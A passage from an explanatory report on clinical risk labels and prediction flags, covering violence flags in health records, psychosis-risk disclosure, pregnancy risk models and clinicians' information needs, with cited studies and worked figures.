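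If the model scores patients silently in the comparison group, as Penn's did before each clinic started, researchers can compare flagged patients whose doctors saw the flag with similar patients whose doctors didn't. A stepped-wedge trial is less suited to measuring survival, however. All the Penn clinics had the prompts by week 17, which left no comparison group after that. Takvorian and colleagues' trial can't show the effect of the flag, because clinicians in every group received it.

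Where a randomised trial isn't possible, a hospital can compare patients' outcomes before and after it introduces a model, though other changes in care could explain any difference. Developers can also build models that estimate how long a patient would live with and without a treatment. Those estimates would be more directly relevant to a doctor deciding whether to give the treatment than a single risk of death, but producing them requires large trials of the treatment, or records complete enough to account for why some patients received it and others didn't.

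Even a good comparison of deaths isn't enough to evaluate conversation prompts, because some patients will knowingly choose a shorter life with less treatment, and counting only deaths would record that choice as harm. Researchers would also need to ask patients what they want, early on and again as the illness progresses, because people change their minds.

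## Violence flags in the patient's record

Predictions of death mostly reach the clinicians treating a patient's illness, but a warning about violence is meant for anyone who comes near the patient. The warning may be a behavioural flag, which staff enter after an incident such as a punch or a threat, or a violence-risk score, which estimates how likely the patient is to become violent. The score can be high even if the patient has never hurt anyone.

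### Flags for past incidents, scores for future ones

*Qualitative Perspectives of Emergency Nurses on Electronic Health Record Behavioral Flags* (Seeburger, Gonzales and colleagues, 2023) describes the flags at one US trauma centre. Any nurse, doctor or technician can add one by filling in a form about the incident. Everyone who later opens the patient's chart sees a pop-up. The hospital doesn't prescribe a response and has no standard process for removing flags.

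VA has stricter rules. Only trained staff may enter its behavioural flag, which appears whenever anyone opens the patient's chart at any VA facility. *Managing Risk and Care* (2025) reports that the flag includes a written reason and sometimes a suggested action, such as calling VA police. Staff must review it at least every two years, and veterans can ask VA to change or remove it. Settings published by WorldVistA, a group that distributes a public version of VA's record software, include a reminder 60 days before the review. About 20,000 flags were active in November 2025, including flags for suicide risk and for patients who might wander off. VA has no central figures on how often staff remove flags, so it's hard to tell whether the reviews have much effect. In 2013, VA's inspector general found that facilities defined disruptive behaviour very differently and were slow to assign flags.

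Paramedics in Peel, a region of Ontario, attach flags to home addresses. *Hazard Flagging as a Risk Mitigation Strategy* (Mausz, Piquette and colleagues, 2024) explains that a supervisor reads each report of violence within 24 hours and adds a flag if more violence seems likely. Dispatchers read the flag to crews on later calls.

Violence-risk scores usually come from a clinician's assessment. V-RISK-10 is a ten-item checklist for patients entering a psychiatric ward. As Seierstad, Bruu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Better safe than sorry*, the clinician considers the items and then judges the risk to be low, moderate or high, without using a formula. OxMIV uses a formula that combines age with 15 other facts, such as past drug misuse, to estimate the risk of violence within 12 months.

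| Warning | What prompts it | Where staff meet it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US trauma centre's flag | An incident | Pop-up and icon in the chart | No standard removal |
| VA's behavioural flag | Behaviour that may endanger people or disrupt care | On opening the chart | Review at least every two years |
| Peel paramedics' flag | An incident, if a supervisor expects another | Dispatcher's message | Expires after one year |
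| V-RISK-10 | Admission to a ward | Patient's record | Meant for one stay, but later staff can read it |
| OxMIV | Assessment by a psychosis service | Risk assessment section of the record | Estimate covers 12 months |

Whiting, Glogowska and colleagues (2026), in *Use of a violence risk prediction tool (Oxford Mental Illness and Violence)*, report that OxMIV had a sensitivity of 71% and a false-positive rate of 34% in English services for people with a first episode of psychosis. In an earlier interview study, Whiting, Glogowska and colleagues (2024), in *Approaches and challenges to assessing risk of violence in first episode psychosis*, put the share of such patients who become violent after first contact with services at about one in ten. If 10% do so within the year, the positive predictive value is:

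(0.71 × 0.10) ÷ (0.71 × 0.10 + 0.34 × 0.90) ≈ 19%

About four in five patients with the "increased" rating would therefore not become violent.

A machine-learning model in an emergency department could flag patients on arrival, before any incident. Suppose such a model were as accurate as OxMIV and 1% of patients became violent (an invented figure). It would flag about a third of all patients, far more than receive incident flags, and only about 2% of those it flagged would become violent.

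### Who gets a flag

*Prevalence of Behavioral Flags in the Electronic Health Record* (Agarwal, Seeburger and colleagues, 2023) examined 426,858 visits to three Philadelphia emergency departments between 2017 and 2019. Of about 195,600 patients, 683 had a flag. Flags were on the records of 4.0 per 1,000 Black patients and 2.4 per 1,000 white patients, and the gap remained after adjustment for age, sex and the circumstances of the visit. *Disparities Associated With Electronic Behavioral Alerts for Safety and Violence Concerns* (Haimovich, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap in ten emergency departments in the north-eastern US. Black patients' adjusted odds of having a safety-related flag were 2.6 times those of white patients. Patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, had about six times the odds of patients with commercial insurance.

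These figures can't show whether staff judged the same behaviour differently, because the records don't identify patients who shouted or hit someone without being flagged. Flagged patients in Philadelphia also averaged about ten visits in three years, compared with about two for the others, so they had more opportunities to be involved in an incident.

*Behavioral Health Flag Use by Race and Ethnicity*, a study of a children's emergency department, comes closer to a fair comparison. It found that Black youths had a flag for high aggression risk more often than white youths, even when staff had recorded similar answers on an aggression-risk tool. Staff may have known things about the patients that the answers didn't cover. But the disparity may also have come from staff discretion, as it may have when NHS clerks skipped unfamiliar names on their call lists.

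In *Inequities in the Application of Behavioral Flags for Hospitalized Pediatric Patients*, Edwell, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that Black children had more flags than white children, particularly among those under eight. The researchers suggest that staff may be reacting to the family as well as the child. If so, some children have a warning in their records because of how an adult behaved.

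### What happens to patients after a flag

Clinicians in Philadelphia ordered fewer laboratory tests, scans and drugs for patients with flags. In the ten-department study, patients left before care was complete in 7.8% of visits with a safety-related flag and 1.5% of visits without a flag.

Agarwal and colleagues also compared flagged Black patients with flagged white patients. Black patients spent a median of 28 minutes in the waiting room, and white patients spent 18. Clinicians ordered no laboratory tests in 43% of Black patients' visits and 37% of white patients' visits, and no imaging in 63% and 56%, respectively.

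None of this shows what effect the flag itself had. Staff more often classed flagged Black patients as less urgent, which could explain some of their waiting. Black patients may also wait longer when they have no flag, so researchers would need to check whether the racial gap is wider among flagged patients than among others. Someone who comes to hospital every few months may not need a test that was normal last time. A patient may leave early because of the same anger or distress that led to the flag.

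A better study would compare flagged patients with unflagged patients who had similar incidents. Nurses at the trauma centre said they sometimes skipped the form because they were exhausted after a 12-hour shift. If those incidents still appear in security logs, the patients involved could serve as a comparison group, since a nurse's tiredness probably has little to do with the care a patient needs months later.

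The evidence linking flags to restraint is weaker still. HealthDay describes a meta-analysis of ten studies in which Black patients in emergency departments were 31% more likely than white patients to be physically restrained, but the meta-analysis did not examine flags. The Neurocritical Care Society's *Behavioral Safety & Patient Alerts in the EMR* (2024) describes a Black man with bleeding around the brain. Staff had noted his history of behavioural problems, and they often restrained him physically or with drugs. He also had outbursts during his stay, so it is impossible to tell how much his history influenced their use of restraint.

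### One patient described in two ways

The best evidence that a label can change care comes from a randomised experiment with 413 medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training). They read a chart note about an invented 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain and, in the US, mainly affects Black people. Of 500 patients who came to the Philadelphia hospitals with sickle cell complaints, 45 had a violence flag.

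Both versions of the note contained the same medical facts. In the neutral one, the man had pain of 10 out of 10 and was "not tolerating" his oxygen mask. In the other, he insisted that his pain was "still a 10" and refused the mask. He was also described as "narcotic dependent" in the second version, which included the detail that he had been hanging out with friends outside McDonald's. The researchers took the negative language from real records.

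Goddu and colleagues' *Correction to: Do Words Matter?* (2019) gives the corrected results. On a scale from 7 to 35, where higher scores mean more positive attitudes to the patient, readers of the negative note averaged 20.3 and readers of the neutral one 25.1. The residents also chose pain treatment, and its strength averaged 4.7 on a scale from 2 to 7 among those who read the negative note, compared with 5.3 among those who read the neutral one.

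Readers were randomly assigned to a note, so differences between patients can't explain these results, though they could explain those of the emergency department studies. Many readers of the negative note noticed that its writer seemed to dislike the patient. Only 45% thought the writer's attitude was neutral or positive, compared with 88% of those who read the neutral note. The bias still affected the group's decisions.

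The experiment tested chart notes rather than flags. The negative note differed from the neutral one in about 20 places, so a single flag might have less effect. But a flag appears before anything else in the chart, and it may contain no medical facts to balance the impression it gives. The participants also came from one medical centre and did not treat real patients. Negative language is fairly uncommon in practice. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* found stigmatising terms about diabetes, drug use or chronic pain in one of every 40 hospital admission notes, and more often in notes about Black patients.

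### Do flags protect staff?

Staff have good reason to want a warning. In a poll that the American College of Emergency Physicians paid for, about two in three emergency physicians and seven in ten nurses reported a physical assault at work within the past year.

More than half of the 25 nurses whom Seeburger and colleagues interviewed believed a flag had prevented a potentially dangerous encounter. One nurse had read flags about a patient who carried a concealed weapon, and the patient then said staff had taken his knife. About a fifth of the nurses said a flag made them more compassionate. But most also found flags unhelpful, because a warning can't stop a patient from becoming violent, and federal law requires emergency departments to see flagged patients anyway. Ontario rehabilitation staff expressed similar doubts in *Rehabilitation professionals’ perspectives and experiences with the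 use of technologies*.

In the 13 months covered by Mausz and colleagues' figures, Peel's paramedics filed 502 reports of violence and supervisors created 99 flags. The odds of another violent incident were six times as high for flagged patients as for patients with a report but no flag. Supervisors had flagged the patients they expected to be violent again, so this difference doesn't mean that the flags provoked violence. The supervisors seem to have chosen fairly well, although crews reported no violence in 88% of later calls to flagged patients.

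The study couldn't show whether flags prevented injuries. A crew that brings police along may still meet a violent patient but be less likely to get hurt. The system also missed some of the worst incidents, because assaults that injured paramedics were less likely to happen in private homes, and the policy didn't cover streets or care homes. The case for flags therefore rests mainly on staff experience. That experience is worth taking seriously, but nurses can't know how an encounter would have gone without the warning.

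### Whose view of stigma?

Whiting and colleagues' study of OxMIV found little concern about labelling. Clinicians used the tool 141 times in a year, and the researchers interviewed 20 of these clinicians. Many thought that a formal score made no difference to stigma, because they already assessed patients' risk of violence without one. One worried that a tool about violence would draw attention to the subject when it wasn't relevant.

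These clinicians were comparing OxMIV with the usual risk assessment, not with no violence assessment. If the usual assessment already stigmatises patients, they would still be stigmatised even if OxMIV added nothing to the stigma.

Staff in Malmö, Sweden, were more worried about V-RISK-10. Lindkvist, Håkansson and Garpenhag interviewed four staff members and two developers of the screening programme for *Ethicality forms a challenge in the implementation of structured violence risk screening* (2026). Some feared that other departments would take a result meant for one stay as a description of the person. "And then it sticks to them," one said. The record system made this more likely by filing the results under "Danger assessment". Staff also sometimes rated unfamiliar patients as high risk to be safe, so a high rating could partly reflect missing information.

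They also thought the rating could be self-fulfilling, because a nurse who enters the room tense, or with several colleagues, may provoke the behaviour it predicted. In Norway, two of the eight staff members whom Seierstad and colleagues interviewed worried that screening would make staff expect violence from psychiatric patients. The two were more worried about their own preconceptions than about misreading by other departments.

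The English and Swedish findings may both be right. OxMIV's users worked in specialist psychosis teams, while the Malmö staff were thinking of hospital departments that had no training in the tool. Neither study tested how a clinician elsewhere responds to a high score.

Most of these opinions came from staff, and the Swedish and Norwegian studies interviewed no patients. Whiting and colleagues interviewed nine patients and three carers, who were positive about OxMIV, but few had direct experience of it. The researchers also struggled to recruit people with a significant history of violence, who have the most to lose from a label. In their 2024 study, clinicians hesitated to raise violence for fear of stigma, while patients and carers saw no reason to avoid the subject. However, one patient said that while in hospital they might have kept quiet about past violence, because they expected more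 restrictions if they disclosed it.

Staff may also be poor judges of how a label affects their own behaviour. The US emergency nurses said that being more cautious didn't lower the quality of their care, yet some had seen flagged patients treated differently. The chart-note experiment is more reliable on this point because it measured readers' decisions.

### Designing a less harmful flag

None of these studies compared flag designs, but they suggest some improvements. The simplest is an expiry date. The trauma centre's nurses still saw flags from 2015 on patients who had caused no trouble since. Agarwal and colleagues suggest removing a flag after a defined period, such as a year, as Peel's paramedics already do. An expiry date has an advantage over a scheduled review, because the flag may stay if nobody does the review.

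Automatic expiry could also remove a warning about someone who is still dangerous, so staff should be able to renew the flag after reviewing it. The reviewer should check how many times the patient has visited since the incident and how those visits went. Ten calm visits are a good reason to let the flag lapse, but if the patient hasn't been back, there is no new evidence to consider.

A flag would also be more useful if it included what triggered the incident and what might prevent another. Staff could act on a flag such as "threatened a nurse after a nine-hour wait; keep him informed about delays" (an invented example), whereas "violent" would mostly make them afraid. Seierstad and colleagues describe a ward that planned for a patient to retreat to his own room with one or two nurses he knew. Such details should come first, since one emergency nurse said people usually don't read the text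 of a flag.

A second person could check the flag before it goes into the record. Peel's supervisors sometimes declined to flag patients whose aggression came from dementia or a treatable illness. That may be fair to the patient, but a confused patient can still injure someone. A note about how to approach him safely might serve everyone better than a hazard flag or no warning. Hospitals also need to limit the number of flags. WorldVistA's *Patient Record Flags Overview* cites VA's advice to use them sparingly so that staff keep paying attention to them. It would be difficult to follow that advice with a model that flagged a third of patients.

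Patients could correct some mistakes themselves, for example by explaining what led to the incident. Veterans have the right to ask VA to remove a flag, but they can use it only if they know they have one. The US emergency nurses disagreed about whether to tell patients. Some thought patients should know that staff had recorded their behaviour, and others feared that telling them would damage their relationship with the people treating them.

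## Telling people they are at risk

Patients who never hear about a violence flag can't be hurt by the news, though staff may still treat them differently. Telling patients about their risk labels avoids that secrecy but may harm them. Researchers have studied this directly with the label "clinical high risk for psychosis", which is given to people who may be developing an illness such as schizophrenia. People with psychosis lose touch with reality, for example by hearing voices or holding firm beliefs that are clearly false. The label comes from an interview, not a prediction model, but it also describes people by something that may never happen to them.

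### Who gets the label and what happens to them

Most people with this label are in their teens or twenties and have already sought help. A specialist interviews them and applies fixed criteria. They can qualify if they have mild psychotic symptoms, have had brief psychotic episodes that ended, or have a genetic risk of psychosis and are coping less well with daily life. About 85% have the mild symptoms.

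The label's official status is unsettled. *DSM-5*, the main US manual of psychiatric diagnoses, lists a closely related condition, attenuated psychosis syndrome, but only among conditions that need further study. According to *A Clinical Perspective on Multidimensional Assessment of Clinical High-Risk States for Psychosis*, this was a compromise after a dispute over false positives, stigma and unnecessary antipsychotic drugs.

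*Discriminative validity of Clinical High-Risk Status for Psychosis among help-seekers* (Raballo, Preti and Poletti, 2026) pooled 14 studies of 4,477 people who had sought help. An estimated 14.7% of those who met the clinical high-risk criteria went on to develop psychosis (95% confidence interval 9.7% to 21.7%), compared with 1.6% of those who didn't. The criteria therefore identify a group at much higher risk, even among people unwell enough to seek help.

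The 14.7% figure is hard to explain to a patient, because the studies followed people for anything from six months to almost ten years. It is probably also too low, because about 22% of the labelled people dropped out and the researchers counted them as not having developed psychosis. *Transition to Psychosis in Individuals at Clinical High Risk* (Salazar De Pablo, Radua and colleagues, 2023) estimates the risk at 15% after one year, 19% after two and 25% after three, based on 130 studies. An older meta-analysis put the three-year risk at 36%, so a clinician who learned that figure may be overstating the danger.

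In the terms used for sepsis flags, about three in four of these labels are false positives after three years. But a patient with a false sepsis flag may have nothing wrong, whereas most people with this label already have distressing symptoms. Salazar de Pablo, Soardo and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical outcomes in individuals at clinical high risk of psychosis*, looked at those who did not develop psychosis. On average their symptoms and daily functioning improved, but only 48.7% recovered enough to count as in remission. Combining the two meta-analyses gives a rough picture of 100 labelled people three years later:

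| Outcome | People |
|---|---|
| Developed psychosis | 25 |
| No psychosis, in remission | 37 |
| No psychosis, not in remission | 38 |

Results are similar after longer follow-up. *Predictors and Moderators of Long-Term Outcome of Persons at Clinical High Risk* reports preliminary results for 504 people in North America, assessed five or more years after they met the high-risk criteria. Of these, 18% had developed psychosis, half of them after the original studies ended, and 60% still had symptoms.

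### Shame about symptoms, secrecy about the label

Labelled people already have symptoms, so any shame they feel could come from the symptoms or the label. Yang, Grivel and colleagues (2025), in *Parsing stigma's relationship with the psychosocial functioning of youth*, tried to separate the two. They recruited 150 people at three US clinics, usually within a month of the assessment and always within six months. The main analysis covered the 113 who said they had been told, or thought, that they were at risk of psychosis. These participants answered each question twice, once about "my symptoms and experiences" and once about being told they were at risk.

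| Average score | About symptoms | About the label |
|---|---|---|
| Shame (3 to 12) | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| Secrecy (0 to 5) | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Unfair treatment by others (5 to 25) | 10.0 | 9.7 |

Participants were more ashamed of their symptoms but more secretive about the label. The difference in unfair treatment could be due to chance.

The researchers then tested how both kinds of stigma were related to self-esteem, quality of life and the loss of friends or other support. After adjusting for symptom severity, they found nine statistically significant associations, eight of which involved stigma about symptoms. In the ninth, people who reported more unfair treatment because of the label had lower self-esteem. One of the eight associations was unexpected, because people who kept their symptoms secret were more satisfied with their health. Yang and colleagues suggest that secrecy may protect some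 young people, for example from bullying at school.

This is reasonable evidence that the label isn't the main source of these young people's shame, but it may understate the label's effect. Participants had known about the label for only a few months. People who hide a label successfully will also report little unfair treatment because of it, so the high score for secrecy may help explain the low score for unfair treatment. The questions about symptoms could cover depression, anxiety or anything else the person had experienced, while the questions about the label covered only psychosis risk. Also, 37 of the 150 participants didn't see themselves as at risk. Some may not have understood what the clinic told them, but others may have rejected the label because they found it shameful.

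An earlier study by the same group helps somewhat with the problem of timing, because its 38 participants had attended a clinic for nearly a year on average. They too felt more stigma about symptoms than about the label. Stigma about symptoms was associated with depression, and stigma about the label with anxiety. Each study measured stigma and wellbeing at the same time, so it is also possible that people felt more stigmatised because they were already depressed or anxious.

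Questioning people before and after they hear the news is a better way to find out how it affects them. *Emotional and stigma-related experiences relative to being told one is at risk* (Woodberry, Powers and colleagues, 2021) was the first study to do this. For most participants, the conversation brought negative stereotypes to mind but also relieved some of their distress. The relief makes sense for someone who has been hearing whispers for months without an explanation. Some of it may have come from talking to a specialist, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate that from the effect of the label.

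The stereotypes can lead to self-stigma, in which people apply society's low opinion of a condition to themselves. Someone who believes that people with schizophrenia are dangerous or never recover may start to expect the same of their own future. Confidentiality can't prevent this, although it can protect patients from other people's reactions.

People with established diagnoses describe similarly mixed reactions. *I Was Embarrassed to Go and See a Counsellor*, a 2026 review of stigma studies, reports that a diagnosis gave some people relief and a better understanding of themselves, while others felt more inadequate. One young man said the diagnosis "made me feel like I am the problem".

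### Should clinicians tell people?

In *A principle‐based framework for disclosing a psychosis risk diagnosis*, Zhang, McConnell and colleagues (2022) argue that clinicians should disclose the diagnosis to nearly everyone who meets the criteria. They rely mainly on patients' right to know and on the benefits of early help. The main objection is that the news may harm people who will never develop psychosis.

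**The right to know.** Patients need to understand their condition to make decisions about treatment and the rest of their lives that fit their own values. Most also want the information. In a survey that Zhang and colleagues cite, every patient and carer wanted to hear something about the risk at some point, and 57% of patients wanted to hear it as early as possible. But 15% preferred to hear the label first and the explanation later or never.

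A European convention on human rights and medicine protects both the right to know and the right not to know. The right not to know is awkward in practice, because people can't refuse information without some idea of what it is. Zhang and colleagues propose that clinicians ask for consent before the interview and explain that it assesses the risk of psychosis. Patients would then know that there is some risk and could decline to hear more.

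The right-to-know argument also assumes that patients will understand what they are told. A family may take "at risk of psychosis" to mean that the illness has already begun. If they do, they are worse informed than before, and the right to know does little to justify telling them that way.

**The benefit of early help.** Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that systematic reviews had not found good evidence for any particular treatment, but they point to other benefits. In one study, patients felt less distressed and more in control of their health after hearing about their risk. Patients can also learn to recognise warning signs, and can make decisions about treatment before a psychotic episode leaves them unable to.

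Much of the help doesn't depend on the label, though. In one group of patients, 47% had sought help mainly for problems such as depression or anxiety, and a clinician can treat those without mentioning psychosis. The argument for telling patients is stronger when knowing the risk would change what they do. About 27% of people with the label have a cannabis use disorder, and advice to stop using cannabis may be more persuasive if they know their risk of psychosis.

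**Harm to people who never develop psychosis.** If 75 of 100 labelled people don't develop psychosis within three years, any harm the label does them may seem to have no offsetting benefit. Zhang and colleagues quote the psychiatrist Cheryl Corcoran's fear that the label could leave such people feeling "fragile, damaged or a little bit sick" and less motivated to pursue their plans. This worry is serious, and a study of people in their first six months with the label can't rule it out.

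But around half of those 75 people still have symptoms after three years, and an explanation may be useful to them even though the predicted illness never came. The label may also cause less overtreatment than critics fear. Zhang and colleagues report that 23% to 27% of patients were already taking antipsychotics when they were referred to specialist services. Guidelines don't recommend these drugs as the first treatment for people who are only at risk, but the specialists' label can't have caused prescriptions that came before it. A proper assessment might lead a doctor to stop some of these prescriptions.

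Overall, the evidence favours telling people they are at risk if they have symptoms and have asked for help, as long as someone has time to explain. There is much less evidence about telling people who feel well and haven't asked for help, and many prediction models flag such people.

### Expected distress and measured distress

People who haven't received bad news may be poor judges of how much it will hurt. For *The Impact and Desirability of News of Risk for Schizophrenia* (2013), Alder, Young and colleagues asked 114 psychology students to imagine learning that they were at risk of various illnesses. The students expected news about schizophrenia to affect them worse than news about depression or diabetes, and about as badly as news about cancer. Those who expected more stigma also expected a worse effect. The students' answers show how frightening the word "schizophrenia" is, but not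 how they would have felt a month after hearing it.

Doctors have made similar predictions about cancer. In a 1961 survey, 90% of physicians preferred not to tell patients they had it, because they expected the news to be deeply disturbing. Zhang and colleagues report that further investigation found no evidence of the feared effects, such as suicide, among patients who were told. The comparison with a risk label is imperfect, because those patients had a disease that would explain what was happening to them. Still, it suggests that a doctor who withholds information to protect a patient should be able to name the harm and explain why it is likely.

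Prenatal screening is a closer comparison, because many women who receive a worrying result turn out to have a healthy pregnancy. A false positive raises anxiety in the short term, even if later tests rule out the problem. Telling people about a risk can therefore harm them even when the result is wrong, partly because they have to wait to find out.

### Labels made by a model: high-risk pregnancy

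Developers have built models that predict complications such as pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy), severe bleeding and premature birth. In *AI-driven high-risk pregnancy prediction*, Ji and Wang (2026) worry that risk labels from these models might cause "predictive anxiety", in which a woman takes a probability as a certainty, and "secondary anxiety", in which extra tests and appointments seem to confirm that something is wrong.

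They illustrate the second with an invented patient whose score rises from "moderate" to "high" at 22 weeks. She gets weekly visits, an extra scan and a home blood pressure monitor. Her doctors mean to reassure her, but she concludes that her body is failing and starts to sleep badly.

Ji and Wang are clear that almost nobody has measured how such scores affect women's mental health. They infer most of the effects from research on other kinds of care:

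| Possible effect of a model's label | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Anxiety after a false alarm | Measured in prenatal screening |
| Anxiety caused by extra monitoring | Women labelled high-risk for premature birth are more anxious, but the label, the monitoring or the danger itself could be the reason |
| Hearing a probability as a certainty | Patients and clinicians struggle to interpret scores from machine-learning tools, and many defer to them |
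| More tests and caesareans "just in case" | A risk that Ji and Wang say researchers still need to test |
| Discrimination by employers or insurers | Some companies share or sell data from apps and wearable devices that track periods and pregnancies |

A model could cause more anxiety than a single screening test, because it can update the score throughout the pregnancy and alarm the same woman several times. It could also help, if a falling score lets her stop the extra appointments. Only a study of real patients could show which happens more often.

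The psychosis studies may be too optimistic a guide to how a risk label affects a pregnant woman who feels well. Their participants had symptoms that the label helped to explain. She has none, so the label may frighten her without giving her the relief of an explanation.

In *Big data, machine learning, and population health*, Bowe, Lightbody and colleagues (2022) discuss models that could predict at birth which children will have poor cognitive development. They warn that calling a child "at risk" could lower parents' and teachers' expectations and damage the child's view of themselves, which could help make the prediction come true. They cite earlier research on expectations, but did not test labels made by a model. Much of the information used in such predictions is about poverty and parents' education, so the label could also seem to blame families for their circumstances.

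### What wording can change

Researchers have tried renaming the psychosis-risk state. In *CAN THE STIGMATIZING RISKS OF THE ‘AT-RISK’ STATE BE REDUCED* (Koren, Radin-Gilboa and colleagues, 2018), 125 adults read about a fictional adolescent with early symptoms. The researchers randomly gave each reader one of two names for the condition, "psychosis risk" or "high-risk reality testing", where reality testing means the ability to tell what is real. Readers who saw the second name expected the adolescent to have a better self-image and more hope, and to be more likely to seek help. They also saw a greater need for care, so the gentler name didn't make the problem seem trivial. In a second experiment, with 254 mental health professionals, "reality-testing loss" had much the same effects compared with "attenuated psychosis".

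Koren and colleagues call these pilot results and published them in a conference abstract without effect sizes. The participants were also judging someone else, so the experiments can't show how a labelled person would feel about the new name, although a kinder reaction from others would help that person.

A new name can also backfire. Zhang and colleagues object to a proposal that clinicians tell some patients only that they may have a "thought disorder", because a patient who looks this up will find it is a defining feature of psychosis and may stop trusting the clinician. "High-risk reality testing" could cause the same problem unless the clinician also mentions psychosis. Koren and colleagues took their inspiration from "high-risk pregnancy", which they consider kinder than "miscarriage risk syndrome". But Ji and Wang worry about the effects of the label "high-risk pregnancy", so a reassuring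 name is unlikely to be enough.

How clinicians describe the size of the risk may matter more. Zhang and colleagues give figures that would support both of these statements:

- "You are 60 times as likely as the average person to develop psychosis in the next three years."
- "Of 100 people with your symptoms, about 43 recover within a year, 41 still have mild symptoms and 16 develop psychosis."

The second is far more useful to a patient. It gives the actual chance and the other possible outcomes, and makes clear that psychosis is the least likely of the three. Ji and Wang recommend the same approach for pregnancy scores, with simple pictures for people who find numbers difficult and a plain statement of how uncertain the estimate is.

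Good wording may have affected the results of this research. Columbia University's *Identifying Youth as “At Risk” for Mental Problems May Be Less Stigmatizing* explains that the 38 people in the earlier stigma study were told that they probably wouldn't develop psychosis and that, if they did, they would get immediate and usually effective treatment. Someone who finds "high risk" in an online record, with nobody there to explain it, could react much worse.

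### What help and review can change

The promise of treatment at Columbia gave patients something to rely on if the prediction came true. A label without an offer of help gives patients only worry, and one participant in Eisner and colleagues' study of relapse alerts thought it would feel like rejection. Ji and Wang propose that every high-risk pregnancy alert should lead to a conversation, a short check for distress and, if the distress continues, a referral for psychological support. Studies of care after a suspected fetal abnormality suggest that prompt counselling can ease distress, but nobody has shown that it does so after a model's alert. Extra monitoring isn't a substitute for counselling, because the monitoring itself may frighten the patient.

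In Yang and colleagues' study, people at risk of psychosis felt more shame, on average, about their symptoms than about the label. This suggests that help should deal with shame about symptoms as well as the label. Explaining only that "at risk" doesn't mean "ill" would leave out the symptoms.

Review matters both before and after the conversation. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which youth mental health clinicians judged patients without the structured interview. Only 53% of the patients they considered at risk met the criteria when properly assessed. Waiting for that assessment before telling patients they were at risk would have spared the other 47% a frightening and mistaken label. Similarly, someone can check a prediction model's flag before the patient hears about it, but not if the patient is messaged automatically.

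A risk label can go out of date after a patient has been told about it. *Course of clinical high-risk of psychosis in patients* (Schultze-Lutter, 2026) followed up patients of one early detection service after a median of about four and a half years. Among the 116 labelled patients who had not developed psychosis, 72.4% no longer met the risk criteria, though they may still have had other problems, such as depression. Unless someone reassesses these patients and tells them the label no longer applies, they may go on believing it, and so may anyone who reads their records.

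## What reviewers are told about a model: the US disclosure rule and its repeal

Clinicians who act on a risk flag, or explain one to a patient, need some idea of what the prediction is based on. Since the end of 2024, US rules have required makers of certified health-record software to disclose facts about the prediction models they supply, such as each model's purpose and performance. The agency that wrote the rules has repealed them, effective 28 December 2026, partly because it doubted that clinicians found the information useful.

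### What a nurse needs to know about one flag

Suppose a nurse at the invented hospital described earlier gets a sepsis flag for one of her patients. It would help her to know what the model predicts, which patients its developers built it for, how often its flags are right at this hospital, and when it tends to fail. She also needs to know which values the model used for this patient's score, how old they were, whether any were missing, and which raised the score most. And she needs to know what the hospital expects her to do about the flag, and how soon.

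The nurse can't use most facts about the model to judge whether this flag is right, because they are the same for every flag. Knowing that only 20% of the invented model's 1,200 flags are right would stop her from assuming that every flagged patient has sepsis, but it wouldn't help her pick out the 240 who do.

Facts about the patient's score can help with that. Suppose the screen shows when a flag depends on a single odd reading that a later measurement contradicts, and this is true of 300 of the 960 wrong flags and 10 of the 240 right ones. If nurses dismissed all 310, 26% of the remaining 890 flags would be right, but the nurses would miss 10 patients with sepsis. It would be safer to repeat the measurement before dismissing the flag.

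A fact about a model can affect a decision about an individual patient if the fact applies only to some patients. If the developers never tested the model on pregnant women, for example, a nurse looking after a pregnant patient has reason to rely less on the score, whether it is high or low. Overall accuracy matters more to the people who choose the model and set its threshold, because they, unlike the nurse, can reject a model whose flags are right only 6% of the time.

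### What nurses and doctors in Brisbane wanted

*Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* (Blythe, Naicker and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with eight nurses and seven doctors at two hospitals in Brisbane, Australia. Both hospitals used an early warning score calculated from a patient's vital signs. When the score is high enough to trigger an alert, the nurse must examine the patient and, depending on the score, notify a doctor or call the emergency team. The larger hospital had about 150,000 of these alerts in 2019, when it had 116,000 admissions.

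The doctors found the score arbitrary and would have preferred the probability of a specific event, such as heart or lung failure. The nurses cared more about recommendations for how to respond to each score. One senior nurse thought a probability could be helpful but said that few clinicians, and certainly few beginners, "think in terms of probabilities". Blythe and colleagues suggest that the two groups differ because nurses mostly receive alerts and pass them on, while doctors respond to them and change the patient's care.

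The experienced nurses complained that telling nurses how to respond was teaching their colleagues to react to scores with fixed responses instead of asking why the patient had changed. Some nurses suspected that a patient was getting worse but did nothing because the score was still below the threshold, which is an omission error. The fixed responses also caused needless work. One junior doctor described night-time calls about patients whose blood pressure was always low and had dipped just below the alert limit.

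These complaints were mostly about responses that the hospital made compulsory. A screen could show a recommended response but let nurses choose another, which would give inexperienced nurses the guidance they wanted without forcing senior nurses to follow it.

Both groups also wanted facts about the patient that the display left out, such as current illnesses, drugs and earlier readings. A low oxygen level may be normal for someone with chronic lung disease, and low blood pressure is expected for some hours while treatment for septic shock takes effect. A single mistaken reading, such as a falsely high breathing rate, could also set off an alert.

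The clinicians wanted to understand the score better too. Nurses had training on it but said nobody at the hospital seemed to know how it worked. Doctors wanted to see how much each measurement had raised or lowered the score, on the same screen as the patient's trends and drugs. One wanted to change a value that wasn't worrying and see what the score would be without it.

However, more information isn't always better. Some clinicians warned that suggesting a diagnosis before anyone had examined the patient could cause tunnel vision. A nurse educator had seen staff become "obsessed" with sepsis when the patient had a different problem.

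The study reports what 15 clinicians wanted to know about a simple score based on vital signs, but it doesn't show whether knowing it would improve their decisions. It may not help, because in the experiments with explanations described earlier, clinicians who could see what had influenced a model often still missed its errors. But many of the things the Brisbane clinicians asked for, such as the patient's usual blood pressure, were ones a nurse could check in a minute.

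### The disclosure rule of 2024

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, sets the standards for certified health-record software. Hospitals and doctors need certified products to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments, according to the National Law Review. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) says that 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified system in 2024. A certification rule can therefore affect nearly every US hospital without regulating hospitals directly.

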